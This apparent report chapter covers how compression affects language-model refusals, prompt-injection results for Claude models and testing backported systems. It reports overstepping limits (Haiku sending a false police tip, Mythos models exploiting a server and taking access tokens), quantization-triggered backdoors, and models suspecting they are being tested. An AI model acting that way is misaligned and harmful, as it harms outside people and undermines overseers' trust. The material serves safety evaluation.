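Phones, cars and factory computers often run models with both lower precision and fewer weights. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 harmful prompts at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and again after removing the smallest 10% or 20% of their weights.

The paper reports the number of prompts on which each compressed model changed its decision and the number on which it stopped refusing. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the number on which it started refusing.

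| Refusals lost / gained | 4-bit weights | 10% of weights removed | 20% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi 3.5 mini, 3.8B | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |

The figures don't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that compression systematically degrades refusals. At four bits, the six models together lost 34 refusals and gained 46. With 20% of the weights removed, they lost 44 and gained 40. Qwen had the most lopsided pruning result, with seven lost and two gained, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

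How they detected refusals adds more doubt. They counted any answer with a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so a model that explained how to make a weapon and warned that it was dangerous would have been counted as refusing. They also cut off every answer at 64 tokens.

Small changes to a model often alter individual decisions without making it more or less safe overall. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found this in 8-bit versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The judged outcome changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the rate of harmful answers did not change significantly in any model.

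If a model must never help with a particular crime, refusing more of the milder requests does not make up for losing a refusal to help with that crime. A developer with such a rule should test requests for help with that crime individually, several times each, rather than rely on the overall refusal rate.

The evidence on pruning is limited. Six models and 100 prompts are too few to rule out a moderate loss of refusals. Li and colleagues tested only the removal of scattered weights, which might do less damage than removing whole units.

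### Thin margins and failed predictions

Several researchers explain lost refusals by how narrowly the model decided in the first place. Suppose a model begins its answer with either a refusal or "Sure", whichever scores higher, and m is the difference between the two scores. If rounding adds a random error with standard deviation σ, the decision flips with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of half σ flips 31% of the time, while one with a margin of three σ flips about once in 740 cases.

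*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this formula on quantized reward models, which score other models' answers. In all 30 combinations of model and method, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below two σ. The formula was less accurate for ordinary language models acting as judges. For one, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

Rounding may also move margins in a consistent direction. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Wu and colleagues proposed that quantization shrinks margins towards zero, and used this idea to predict flips in 16 language models. In the decision-making network that *Sirius-Tiamat* examines, rounding instead lowered most margins by a similar amount, and by more at fewer bits. In both accounts, the decisions that flip are those with small margins.

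This fits a suggestion by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, that safety training may leave a sharp boundary between refusing and helping, which a small change to the weights can push a model across. Similarly, *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that quantization mostly made agents' existing errors more frequent and hardly ever created new ones.

Thin margins help explain which requests are at risk, but not whether a given version will refuse more or less. In Kaya's experiments, the 4-bit versions of two models changed in opposite directions. When the first words of a compliant reply were already written for it, 4-bit Qwen 2.5 3B gave harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests written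 in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

Kaya then made versions with weight errors the same size as the rounding errors but in a different pattern. Across six such versions of each model, the average change was close to zero. When Kaya reversed the sign of the rounding errors, both models changed in the opposite direction, though neither reversal was statistically significant by itself. Halving the rounding errors in Llama still reduced compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed its ability to predict text.

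The direction of the shift therefore depends on the particular errors in a version, not on their size. Some of the six random patterns moved Llama by as much as 7 points, so a large shift can occur without anything specific to quantization. Each new version of a model is a little like another random draw, so testing one version reveals little about the next.

This could explain why studies of the same model disagree. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 22.7 percentage points after AWQ and 20.9 after GPTQ. In Kaya's tests, AWQ did not significantly change the same model's answers to jailbreaks, and GPTQ made it comply slightly less often. The two studies used different prompts and conversion software, so the name of the method is not enough to predict how a converted model will behave.

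Researchers have also looked for a warning sign inside the network, which would be cheaper than testing refusals. Kadadekar tried four:

- how much the model's uncertainty about its first token changed
- whether the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had moved
- whether the model's confidence had drifted
- how much rounding error fell on the units most active on harmful prompts

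None of them separated the dangerous versions from the others. The direction hardly moved in any version, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 even where refusals had fallen sharply. The units linked to harmful prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, which supports the idea that refusals are especially vulnerable to rounding error. But this happened in safe versions as well as dangerous ones.

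This part of the study had only 17 versions, too few for a correlation below about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so it could have missed a modest warning sign. However, Kaya's results add to the doubt. The internal state of 4-bit Qwen 2.5 3B moved away from refusal along that direction, as expected, but it moved nearly as far in two other versions that behaved no worse than the original.

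Kadadekar had more success with the wording of refusals. A score based on changes in their opening phrases and length flagged all ten versions that refused much less often while their quality stayed stable or nearly stable. It put 23 of the 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar set the score's weights and cutoffs using the same versions, so it may do worse on new ones. Computing the score also requires collecting the compressed model's answers to harmful requests, which is most of the work of testing refusals directly.

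### Models above 70 billion parameters

Larger models may have more room for rounding errors to cancel out. Evidence from Mistral's models is consistent with this, since the 24-billion-parameter model kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache while the 7-billion-parameter model lost 15.2% of them. But at the lower precision of a 2-bit cache, Qwen 2.5 72B lost 98.4% of its refusals despite its size.

That result concerns the cache, and the refusal tests of rounded weights by Kadadekar and by Li and colleagues stop at 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models of up to 70 billion parameters at three and four bits, but they measured errors on ordinary web text. The same passages tended to produce large errors whichever method they used, with an average correlation of 0.82 between methods. If harmful requests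 behaved the same way, switching methods would not help much, but the choice of method made a large difference in Kadadekar's and Kaya's smaller models. The operator of a very large model therefore can't tell from these studies whether 4-bit weights preserve its refusals.

### When compression does little harm

In some studies, quantizing models to four bits hardly reduces their safety. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) compares about 322,000 responses from nine models at 16 bits, 8 bits with GPTQ and 4 bits with AWQ. In seven of the nine, attacks succeeded no more often at four bits than at 16. The clear exception was SmolLM3 3B, the least safe model to begin with, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. This could be because a model that often complies with attacks probably refuses many of the others only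 narrowly.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also reports small changes. Gemma 7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of harmful prompts at full precision, 93.7% after AWQ and 93.4% after GPTQ. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.3% to 80.6% after AWQ, a drop smaller than the standard deviation of about 3 points. Results were less favourable in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), where 8-bit quantization preserved safety but 4-bit weights tended to reduce it, by 10.5% in Llama 3.

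These findings conflict less with Kadadekar's than they seem to. The models that lost the most in that study had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 7B was the only one whose AWQ and GPTQ versions both avoided a severe loss. A 4-bit version of a firmly aligned model with 7 billion parameters or more will probably refuse about as often as the original. But Mistral 7B lost 12 to 16 points in the same two formats, so that probability is a weak basis for release.

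Eight-bit integer weights are much safer. None of Kadadekar's 8-bit versions changed by more than 2.6 points on the judge's measure, and none of Kaya's shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests. The 5-bit and 6-bit GGUF versions did about as well. Compression at these levels does little harm to refusals in ordinary chat models of up to about 8 billion parameters, provided the operator doesn't also compress the cache. The pruned driving policy that froze at stop lines in INT8 shows that this doesn't hold for every network or combination of methods.

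It also doesn't extend to models from an untrusted source, because someone can prepare a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

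## Giving smaller language models the same freedom to act

A model that only answers questions can stay fairly safe by refusing the harmful ones. An agent that browses the web, runs code or sends email must also ignore instructions that strangers hide in what it reads, and recognise when an action could hurt someone. Developers usually build these features for their strongest model and then decide whether to offer them on smaller, cheaper ones.

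Companies seldom disclose whether they distilled a small model from a large one, so a comparison between one company's small and large models reflects differences in training as well as size.

### Large and small models under the same attacks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model at the time, allows a fairly detailed comparison with the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each prompt-injection test, the model came across planted instructions while doing a task. Some tests put them in a file or website that the model encountered while operating a computer by clicking and typing. Others put them in a message in a simulated email or Slack account, or in the output of a command. An attack succeeded if the model left its task to follow the planted instructions.

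Anthropic later tested its Chrome extension with both models and with Opus 4.5, which is larger still. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and combined techniques known to work.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, or of harmful coding requests that the model did not refuse, so lower is better.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
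| Browser extension, model alone | 12.0% | 13.8% | 8.0% | About 2,200–3,200 attempts per figure |
| Browser extension, improved safeguards | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.4% | About 2,200–3,200 attempts per figure |
| Operating a computer, model alone | 27.8% | 22.0% | – | Not given |
| Operating a computer, with safeguards | 7.6% | 17.4% | – | Not given |
| Email, Slack and shared documents, model alone | 7.5% | 8.0% | – | Not given |
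| Running commands, model alone | 6.6% | 4.0% | – | Not given |
| Harmful coding requests, model alone | 30.6% | 33.1% | – | 49 requests |
| Harmful coding requests, final safeguards | 0.8% | 4.5% | – | 49 requests |

Haiku matches or beats Sonnet in about half of these rows, and Opus is ahead of both in the browser. If the attempts were independent, a gap as wide as 2.4% versus 1.9% would arise by chance about one time in five, and one as wide as 2.4% versus 1.4% less than 2% of the time. But many attempts took place in the same environment, so the real uncertainty is greater.

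Haiku's best result, when operating a computer, probably had little to do with the model itself. Classifiers for detecting planted instructions cut successful attacks by nearly three quarters, compared with about a fifth for Sonnet. Anthropic may have improved the classifiers between the two releases. In the browser, where all three models had the improved safeguards, attacks succeeded most often against Haiku.

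Haiku refused slightly more of the harmful coding requests than Sonnet, but it was worse at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. Anthropic also gave the models 61 requests that were sensitive but permitted, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Without safeguards, Haiku helped with 88.9% of them and Sonnet with 97.5%. On K, a measure Du, Yi and colleagues proposed for how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, Haiku scores about 2.9 and Sonnet 4.4.

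Anthropic's existing safety prompts also suited Haiku less well. They raised its refusals of harmful requests to 96.3% but lowered its help with permitted ones to 81.5%. Anthropic rewrote the prompts before release, and Haiku then refused 99.2% of harmful requests and helped with 87.7% of permitted ones. With the same new prompts, Sonnet refused 95.5% of harmful requests and helped with every permitted one. A developer that moves an agent to a smaller model therefore has to test the model and retest the safeguards.

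Ordinary chat tests would have revealed none of this. Haiku responded safely to 99.4% of plainly harmful requests in chat and Sonnet to 99.3%.

Other companies have published less to compare. VentureBeat, a technology news site, found that OpenAI had published an injection test of GPT-5.5 for one kind of use, its connectors to other services, and that Google had published none for Gemini 3.x. Anthropic had published four for Opus 4.8.

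### Destructive actions and newer models

For destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked, the published figures are more useful for comparing model generations than model sizes. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, gives a total failure rate of 25.0% for Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Both are large models, so a newer model can be far safer than an older one without a size difference that matters to customers.

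The agent tests in Haiku 4.5's system card cover malicious use and prompt injection but include no separate test of destructive actions. The nearest substitute is an automated audit in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour in 830 conversations. One of the audit's scores covered high-impact actions that nobody had requested, and Anthropic found no large difference between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on any score.

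Resistance to injection has improved quickly too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. A difference between Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 would therefore mostly reflect their release dates rather than their sizes. Customers still face that comparison if Anthropic updates its large models more often than its small ones.

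### What one or two per cent becomes

If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%, and it rises to 87% if each has a 2% chance. The next table applies the formula to the browser extension with its improved safeguards.

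| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Expected successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1.4% | 13% | 76% | 1.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 17% | 85% | 1.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 22% | 91% | 2.4 |

A single attack is 1.7 times as likely to succeed against Haiku as against Opus, but the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is only 1.2 times as high. The ratio is smaller because, over 100 attacks, at least one is likely to succeed against either model. The expected number of successful attacks is still 1.7 times as high for Haiku, and that number is the better measure if each successful attack does separate damage, such as leaking another customer's file.

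Real attempts are often not independent. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% after eight tries, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. Situations evidently vary widely in how easy they are to attack, so repeating an attack in a hard one adds little chance of success. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts on the same model succeeded.

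Suppose a model has an average attack success rate of 1% because attacks succeed 10% of the time on one page in ten and never on the rest. An attacker who picks a page at random and tries it 100 times will break through about 10% of the time. If a second model has two such weak pages in ten, its average is 2% and the attacker will break through about 20% of the time. The figures of 63% and 87% still apply to an agent that meets 100 different attacks on pages drawn at random, as a busy browsing agent might. A developer needs to know whether its agent faces repeated attacks on one page or attacks spread across many before deciding how much a percentage point matters.

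The setting can also matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 was completely resistant in constrained coding but failed often when it worked through a screen, a much larger change than any between Haiku and Sonnet in the first table.

### Which models may act without asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a manual mode in which it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode for Opus 4.6 and the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. In May 2026, Anthropic brought it to the Pro plan for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus.

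Sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now normally start in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a session starts in manual mode if its model does not support auto mode.

Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's list of the models that can use auto mode on cloud services such as Amazon's. Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and later, and Fable qualify, but Haiku, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 do not. Anthropic had earlier limited auto mode on these services to Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so the mid-sized Sonnet got it later than the larger Opus models.

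The list doesn't include reasons for the choice of models. Size cannot be the only reason, because the list also excludes Opus 4.5, which resisted browser attacks better than Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic may have tested auto mode only with newer models, or found that older models cope badly when the reviewing model blocks an action.

The exclusion also may not make Haiku's users safer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Most of those prompts were presumably for harmless commands. But if users approved dangerous actions as readily as the rest, manual review would stop only 3% of them. In that case, a Haiku user who approves prompts without checking them may have weaker protection than an Opus user who sees hardly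 any.

Anthropic would still need to test auto mode with Haiku before offering it. Suppose the reviewing model misses one dangerous action in ten. If one in every 10,000 actions a large model attempts is dangerous, and two in every 10,000 for a small model, then one dangerous action per 100,000 gets through with the large model and two with the small one. Review makes both models safer, but the small model's rate is still twice as high. The ratio could be higher still if the small model makes kinds of mistakes that seldom came up when the reviewing model was tested.

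Claude Code also has a mode that skips nearly all checks, which Anthropic recommends only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. Its guide to common setups lists a supported model as a requirement for auto mode but not for this one. A developer can apparently give Haiku almost complete freedom on an isolated machine, but can't use auto mode to give it freedom with review on an ordinary one. This is defensible if the isolation holds, because mistakes on an isolated machine are easy to discard.

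### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude models. One was submitting a sensitive form on a real website, a case that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes in detail.

Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved homicide that included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

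Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not prohibited submitting forms. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), the company found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the incident, and then found that the tip had been marked as spam in the website's records and that nobody had forwarded it to them.

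A spam filter, not the model or its developer, therefore prevented the harm. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, which is plausible because the whole job consisted of made-up exercises. But a false tip can waste an investigator's time or point to an innocent person, whatever the sender intended.

The instructions were also at fault. Selecting pages at random gave the agent access to any form on the public web, but the list of forbidden actions covered only the dangers somebody had thought of. A rule against submitting anything would have stopped any model that obeyed it from sending this tip.

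### What larger models did

Size would be a tempting explanation if only Haiku had behaved this way. Anthropic's disclosures include several actions by much stronger models:

- Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. One script on the server gave out any file on request, so the model downloaded the script's source code, spotted a flaw there and exploited it to run commands on the server.
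- Claude Mythos 5 took valid access tokens from the settings of a property map run by a local government, then sent its own requests straight to the map's server.
- Mythos 5 also took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee.

In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%). The test required turning off Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking, so the rate does not describe the product that customers use.

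Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

These cases show that larger models overstep too. They do not show which size does so more often, because Anthropic reported individual cases without the number of comparable runs for each model. A fair test would give Haiku and a larger model the same tasks on copies of the same pages, with forms that have no real effect, and count how often each model submits something it shouldn't.

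The failures look different in kind. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. The Mythos models did this with some skill. Nothing was blocking Haiku, which treated a homicide form like any other. One tip is not enough to show that small models are prone to this, but it is a reason to test a small model's judgement about consequences as well as its obedience to explicit limits.

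Anthropic offers developers a compromise in which Haiku or Sonnet carries out the task and Opus advises on key decisions, according to thezvi's *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*. This would cost much less than running Opus throughout. But if the small model decides when to ask for advice, it has to recognise key decisions, and the Haiku that filled in the police form gave no sign of having recognised one.

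### Whether a weaker model does less harm

Small models are less of a worry when harm takes skill, because they are less capable of causing it. Mythos Preview's route into the university server had several steps, and a weaker model might well have failed at one of them. Anthropic applied the same reasoning when it released Haiku 4.5 under a lower tier of safeguards than Sonnet 4.5, after its tests put Haiku well below the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons.

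The argument fails for actions that require only access. Any model that can fill in a form can send a false tip, and any model that can run commands can delete a folder. In a prompt injection, the attacker also supplies the plan. Being weaker did not consistently protect Haiku from these attacks. When both models ran without safeguards, fewer attacks succeeded against Haiku than against Sonnet in the browser and in email and documents, but more succeeded when the models operated a computer or ran commands.

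Large models are not reliably better at refusing harmful agent tasks either. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were unusually open to misuse when operating a computer through its screen. In some tests they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Capability does matter for this kind of harm, because better help is more dangerous.

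Small models are also used for more tasks. Anthropic recommends Haiku for jobs in which many copies run in parallel. If Haiku costs a third as much as Sonnet and a company uses the savings to run three times as many tasks, its agents will face three times as many attacks. At the browser attack success rates of 2.4% for Haiku and 1.9% for Sonnet, about 3.8 times as many attacks will succeed. Haiku would be safer overall only if the average successful attack did less than about a quarter as much damage as one on Sonnet, which is unlikely when both models have the same access to the same accounts.

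The belief that small models are less dangerous can also lead to less testing. Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 a lighter alignment assessment because it did not advance the frontier of capability, and did not examine its internal workings as it had Sonnet 4.5's. In about 9% of the audit conversations, Haiku openly speculated that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour there harder to trust. Anthropic concluded that this speculation was very unlikely to be hiding urgent problems, partly because Sonnet 4.5, which it called similar, had done well in its own examination and in use.

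That is an inference from one platform to another, and its strength depends on how similar the two models are. Their similar audit scores support it, but they differed in how well they resisted attacks while operating a computer, which is a reason not to rely on it for agents. A company can reasonably test a small model less for dangerous knowledge, but it should test just as thoroughly what the model does with a browser or a command line.

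### Robots that run without the cloud

The gap between a model's capability and the harm it can do is clearest in robots, because a small model moves the same arm with the same force as a large one. In June 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs on the robot's own computer and turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. It suits places with a poor connection, or tasks that can't wait for a distant server.

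In Google's full system, a larger reasoning model checks whether an instruction is safe, the action model proposes movements, and a low-level controller limits force and speed. The on-device release includes only the action model. Google advised developers to supply their own controller and to add the safety check by connecting the robot to Google's Live API, an online service. It also recommended using its benchmark for unsafe instructions to test the complete robot.

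The two missing layers catch different mistakes. A controller can stop an arm from swinging into someone, but it applies the same limits whether the cup in the gripper holds water or bleach. The reasoning model is needed to keep the robot from handing the bleach to a child. A robot that relies on the Live API for this check loses it when the connection drops, but the action model can keep running. The developer then has to add a second check that runs on the robot, restrict the robot to objects and tasks that are safe without one, or make it stop whenever it goes offline.

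## Testing a backported system before release

A robot that loses its safety check when it goes offline can pass every test in a laboratory with a good connection. To find such a fault, the developer has to test the backported system in the form and conditions in which customers will use it. A sensible procedure has seven steps:

1. List the safety properties, such as stopping at stop lines or refusing to help with a crime.
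2. Choose what to compare the backport with.
3. For each property, fix the largest acceptable loss and the results that would end the test.
4. Test after every compression stage.
5. Test the final version on the real device, hot and under full load.
6. Release it to a small group.
7. Widen the release in steps.

The first three steps come before any results because a developer that has already paid for a backport will be tempted to explain away a failure. The list also needs properties that an overcautious system would lack, since a model that refuses everything passes every test of refusals and a car that never moves runs no red lights. Kadadekar therefore flagged a compressed language model for over-refusal if its refusals rose by at least 5 percentage points while its quality fell by at least 5.

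### What to compare the backport with

Suppose an older car's current software runs 8 of every 10,000 red lights, the backport that would replace it runs 4, and the backport's teacher, which drives a newer car, runs 1.

| Comparison | Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| With the version it replaces | Should owners of the older car install it? | Yes, because it runs half as many red lights. |
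| With its teacher | Does the newer car's safety record apply to it? | No, because it runs four times as many. |
| With a fixed limit | Is it safe enough for the freedom it will have? | That depends on the supervision. |

If 1,000 of the older cars each meet 200 red lights a day, the backport will try to run a total of 80 lights a day. If drivers catch 95% of these mistakes, the cars will still run four red lights a day, while a driverless fleet would run all 80. Comparing the backport with the old version and with its teacher can't settle whether either number is acceptable, since the old version may have been dangerous and even the teacher may not be fit to drive alone. Tesla's claim of improved safety for v14 Lite was presumably based only on a comparison with the old version.

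Irfan and colleagues built two of the comparisons into the pass rule for their toy cars. For checks where a lower number is better, a version m passes a task if every check k meets both conditions:

q(m) ≤ τ and q(m) − q(original) ≤ δ

Here q is the measured quantity, such as the share of runs with a missed stop, τ is a fixed limit and δ is the largest loss allowed relative to the original network. Suppose τ is 5% and δ is 2 points. If the original misses a stop in 1% of runs, the backport may do so in up to 3%. If the original misses a stop in 4% of runs, the backport may do so in only up to 5%, because the fixed limit is lower than the 6% that the relative condition would allow. The relative condition separates the effect of compression from weaknesses the original already had. The fixed limit is needed because the backport of a poor original could meet the relative condition and still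 miss too many stops.

### How large a loss to allow

If a system's refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 98% to 96%, the number of harmful answers doubles. A service that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day would answer 40 of them instead of 20. A test with a margin of half a percentage point would allow 25 harmful answers a day. The developer should base the margin on how many extra failures it can justify, even if a wider margin would make the test cheaper. For the worst failures, such as detailed help with a nerve agent, a single confirmed case should end the test.

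Small losses also add up. If a company compares each new version only with the one before and allows a drop of half a percentage point each time, five versions could take the refusal rate from 98% to 95.5%. Every version would pass, yet harmful answers would more than double. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. The company can prevent it by also comparing every version with the same fixed reference.

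### A worked non-inferiority test

An ordinary statistical test is used to detect a difference between two versions, and with a small sample it can easily miss a real one. If the reference refuses 49 of 50 harmful prompts and the backport refuses 46, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the true loss could be as large as 13 percentage points. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the backport is worse by at least the margin, and the backport passes only if the results make that implausible.

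When both versions have the same true refusal rate p and each gets its own random sample of prompts, the number of prompts per version is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the margin. The figure 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin. The figure 0.842 gives a version that is exactly as good an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call the test's power. With p at 0.98 and a margin of 2 points, the test needs about 610 prompts per version. A margin of half a point is a quarter as wide and needs 16 times as many, about 9,700.

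Suppose the reference refuses 598 of its 610 prompts. The backport must refuse at least 595 to pass, because at 594 its true refusal rate could be as much as 2.1 percentage points lower than the reference's.

A power of 80% means one in five backports that are as good as the original will fail the test. A backport that is really half a point worse, which is well within the margin, has only about a 55% chance of passing. A developer that expects compression to make the system slightly worse should therefore plan for a larger sample.

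Testing several properties also increases the sample needed. An equally good backport that has to pass ten independent tests with 80% power each will pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising the power of each test to 98% brings that to 82%, but requires about 1,340 prompts per version for each property. A version that is too weak on one property still has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore of passing all ten.

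Trying more versions raises the chance that one passes the test by luck. If a developer tries 20 compressed versions that are all too weak, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer should therefore tune its versions on one set of prompts and test the final candidate on another set that nobody has used.

In the example above, the developer can stop the test at the backport's 16th failure, because the backport can no longer pass. Stopping early because the results look good is a mistake unless the developer has planned for it, since each extra check of the results gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

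### Running both versions on the same prompts

If the two versions get different prompts, one may happen to get harder ones. Giving both the same prompts removes that source of error, and only the prompts on which they disagree then affect the comparison. If the versions are equally good overall, the formula becomes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × s / d²

where s is the share of prompts that one version refuses and the other answers. If they disagree on 1% of prompts, a margin of half a point needs about 2,500 prompts instead of 9,700 per version. The saving disappears if the two versions never fail on the same prompt. They then disagree on 4% of prompts, and the test needs about 9,900.

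With a 2-point margin and 1% disagreement, the formula gives 155 prompts. That is too few to trust, because the developer would expect to see only one or two disagreements.

Using the same prompts also exposes failures that cancel out in the overall refusal rate. Suppose a backport starts refusing 15 requests for fake restaurant reviews and stops refusing 15 requests for help with stalking. Its refusal rate is unchanged, but it has become more dangerous. The developer should read every lost refusal and set a separate margin for each serious kind of request.

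Averaging over several models can mislead in the same way, because opposite trends like those in Kadadekar's study disappear in a single figure.

### Testing after every stage

A test of the final version can show that something is wrong without showing which compression step caused it. Irfan and colleagues could trace the car's freezing at the stop line to quantization because the 32-bit network had passed and was not trained further before it was quantized. The quantized network also produced the same zero commands when they repeated the run, which ruled out a temporary fault in the software that ran it. A developer that had tested only the quantized network might have spent weeks redoing the pruning.

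Failing an intermediate test need not end the project. The pruned network failed all five tasks, but distillation then restored its performance on them. Intermediate tests can therefore be fairly small, as long as the final version goes through the full test regardless of earlier results.

Irfan and colleagues also recommend that developers scrutinise the data used to repair a compressed network as closely as the test set, because in their study that data determined which behaviours came back. They add that tests should always include situations where the car has to stop and then set off again, since both INT8 versions of the repaired network failed there.

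### On the real device, hot and busy

A network can behave differently on the customer's device because the device may do the arithmetic differently. Some processors silently carry out 16-bit calculations in 32 bits, so a developer could unknowingly test a 16-bit network at the higher precision. Irfan and colleagues checked for this before accepting their 16-bit version.

Their measurements also show that a developer can't work out a network's speed and size from the number of bits. The 16-bit version halved the memory for the network's parameters but took 26% longer to choose an action, apparently because the processor had no built-in support for 16-bit arithmetic. The INT8 version was faster, but its file was larger than the 32-bit version's because the extra data describing such a small network took up more space than the smaller parameters saved. These results could all be different on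 a car's chip.

For a language model, the device used for testing includes the software that serves the model. Qwen 2.5 7B kept its refusals when an 8-bit cache was simulated, but did not keep them when real serving software used an 8-bit cache.

The developer should run the heat test on a worn car with the cameras recording and every other program active. It should start measuring only once the chip's temperature stops rising, because the computer may still be cool after ten minutes. It should also heat the computer past its limit to check that the driver or the backup computer takes over in time.

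Late decisions do most harm when they are clustered. A car that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour, and if 99.9% of them are on time, 72 are late. These may do no harm if they are spread over the hour, but if they all come in a row, the car drives on late commands for 3.6 seconds, which is 47 metres at 13 metres per second. The developer should therefore record how many late decisions occur in a row as well as the total.

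### What the test set can miss

Even a large test may contain too few of the cases that matter. If one in 10,000 requests to a service is of a particular dangerous kind, a random sample of 610 requests has only a 6% chance of including one. The developer has to add such cases deliberately and report their results separately, because an overall score that includes them doesn't reflect ordinary use.

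A second problem is that developers often reuse the stronger system's tests, which can miss failures specific to the weaker one. Many driving tests will cover situations that the stronger car once failed and its engineers then fixed. Nobody will have written a test for a small object that the newer cameras always showed clearly but the older ones blur. Attacks written for a large language model may likewise miss the weaknesses of a small one. The developer should search for new failures in the backported system itself, for example by running an automated attacker against it, and should test a driving network on images from the older car's cameras.

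The developer's choice of prompts can also bias the comparison. If it keeps only prompts that the teacher refused, the teacher scores 100% and the backport can only match it or look worse. If it collects prompts that the old version answered wrongly, almost any new version will look like an improvement.

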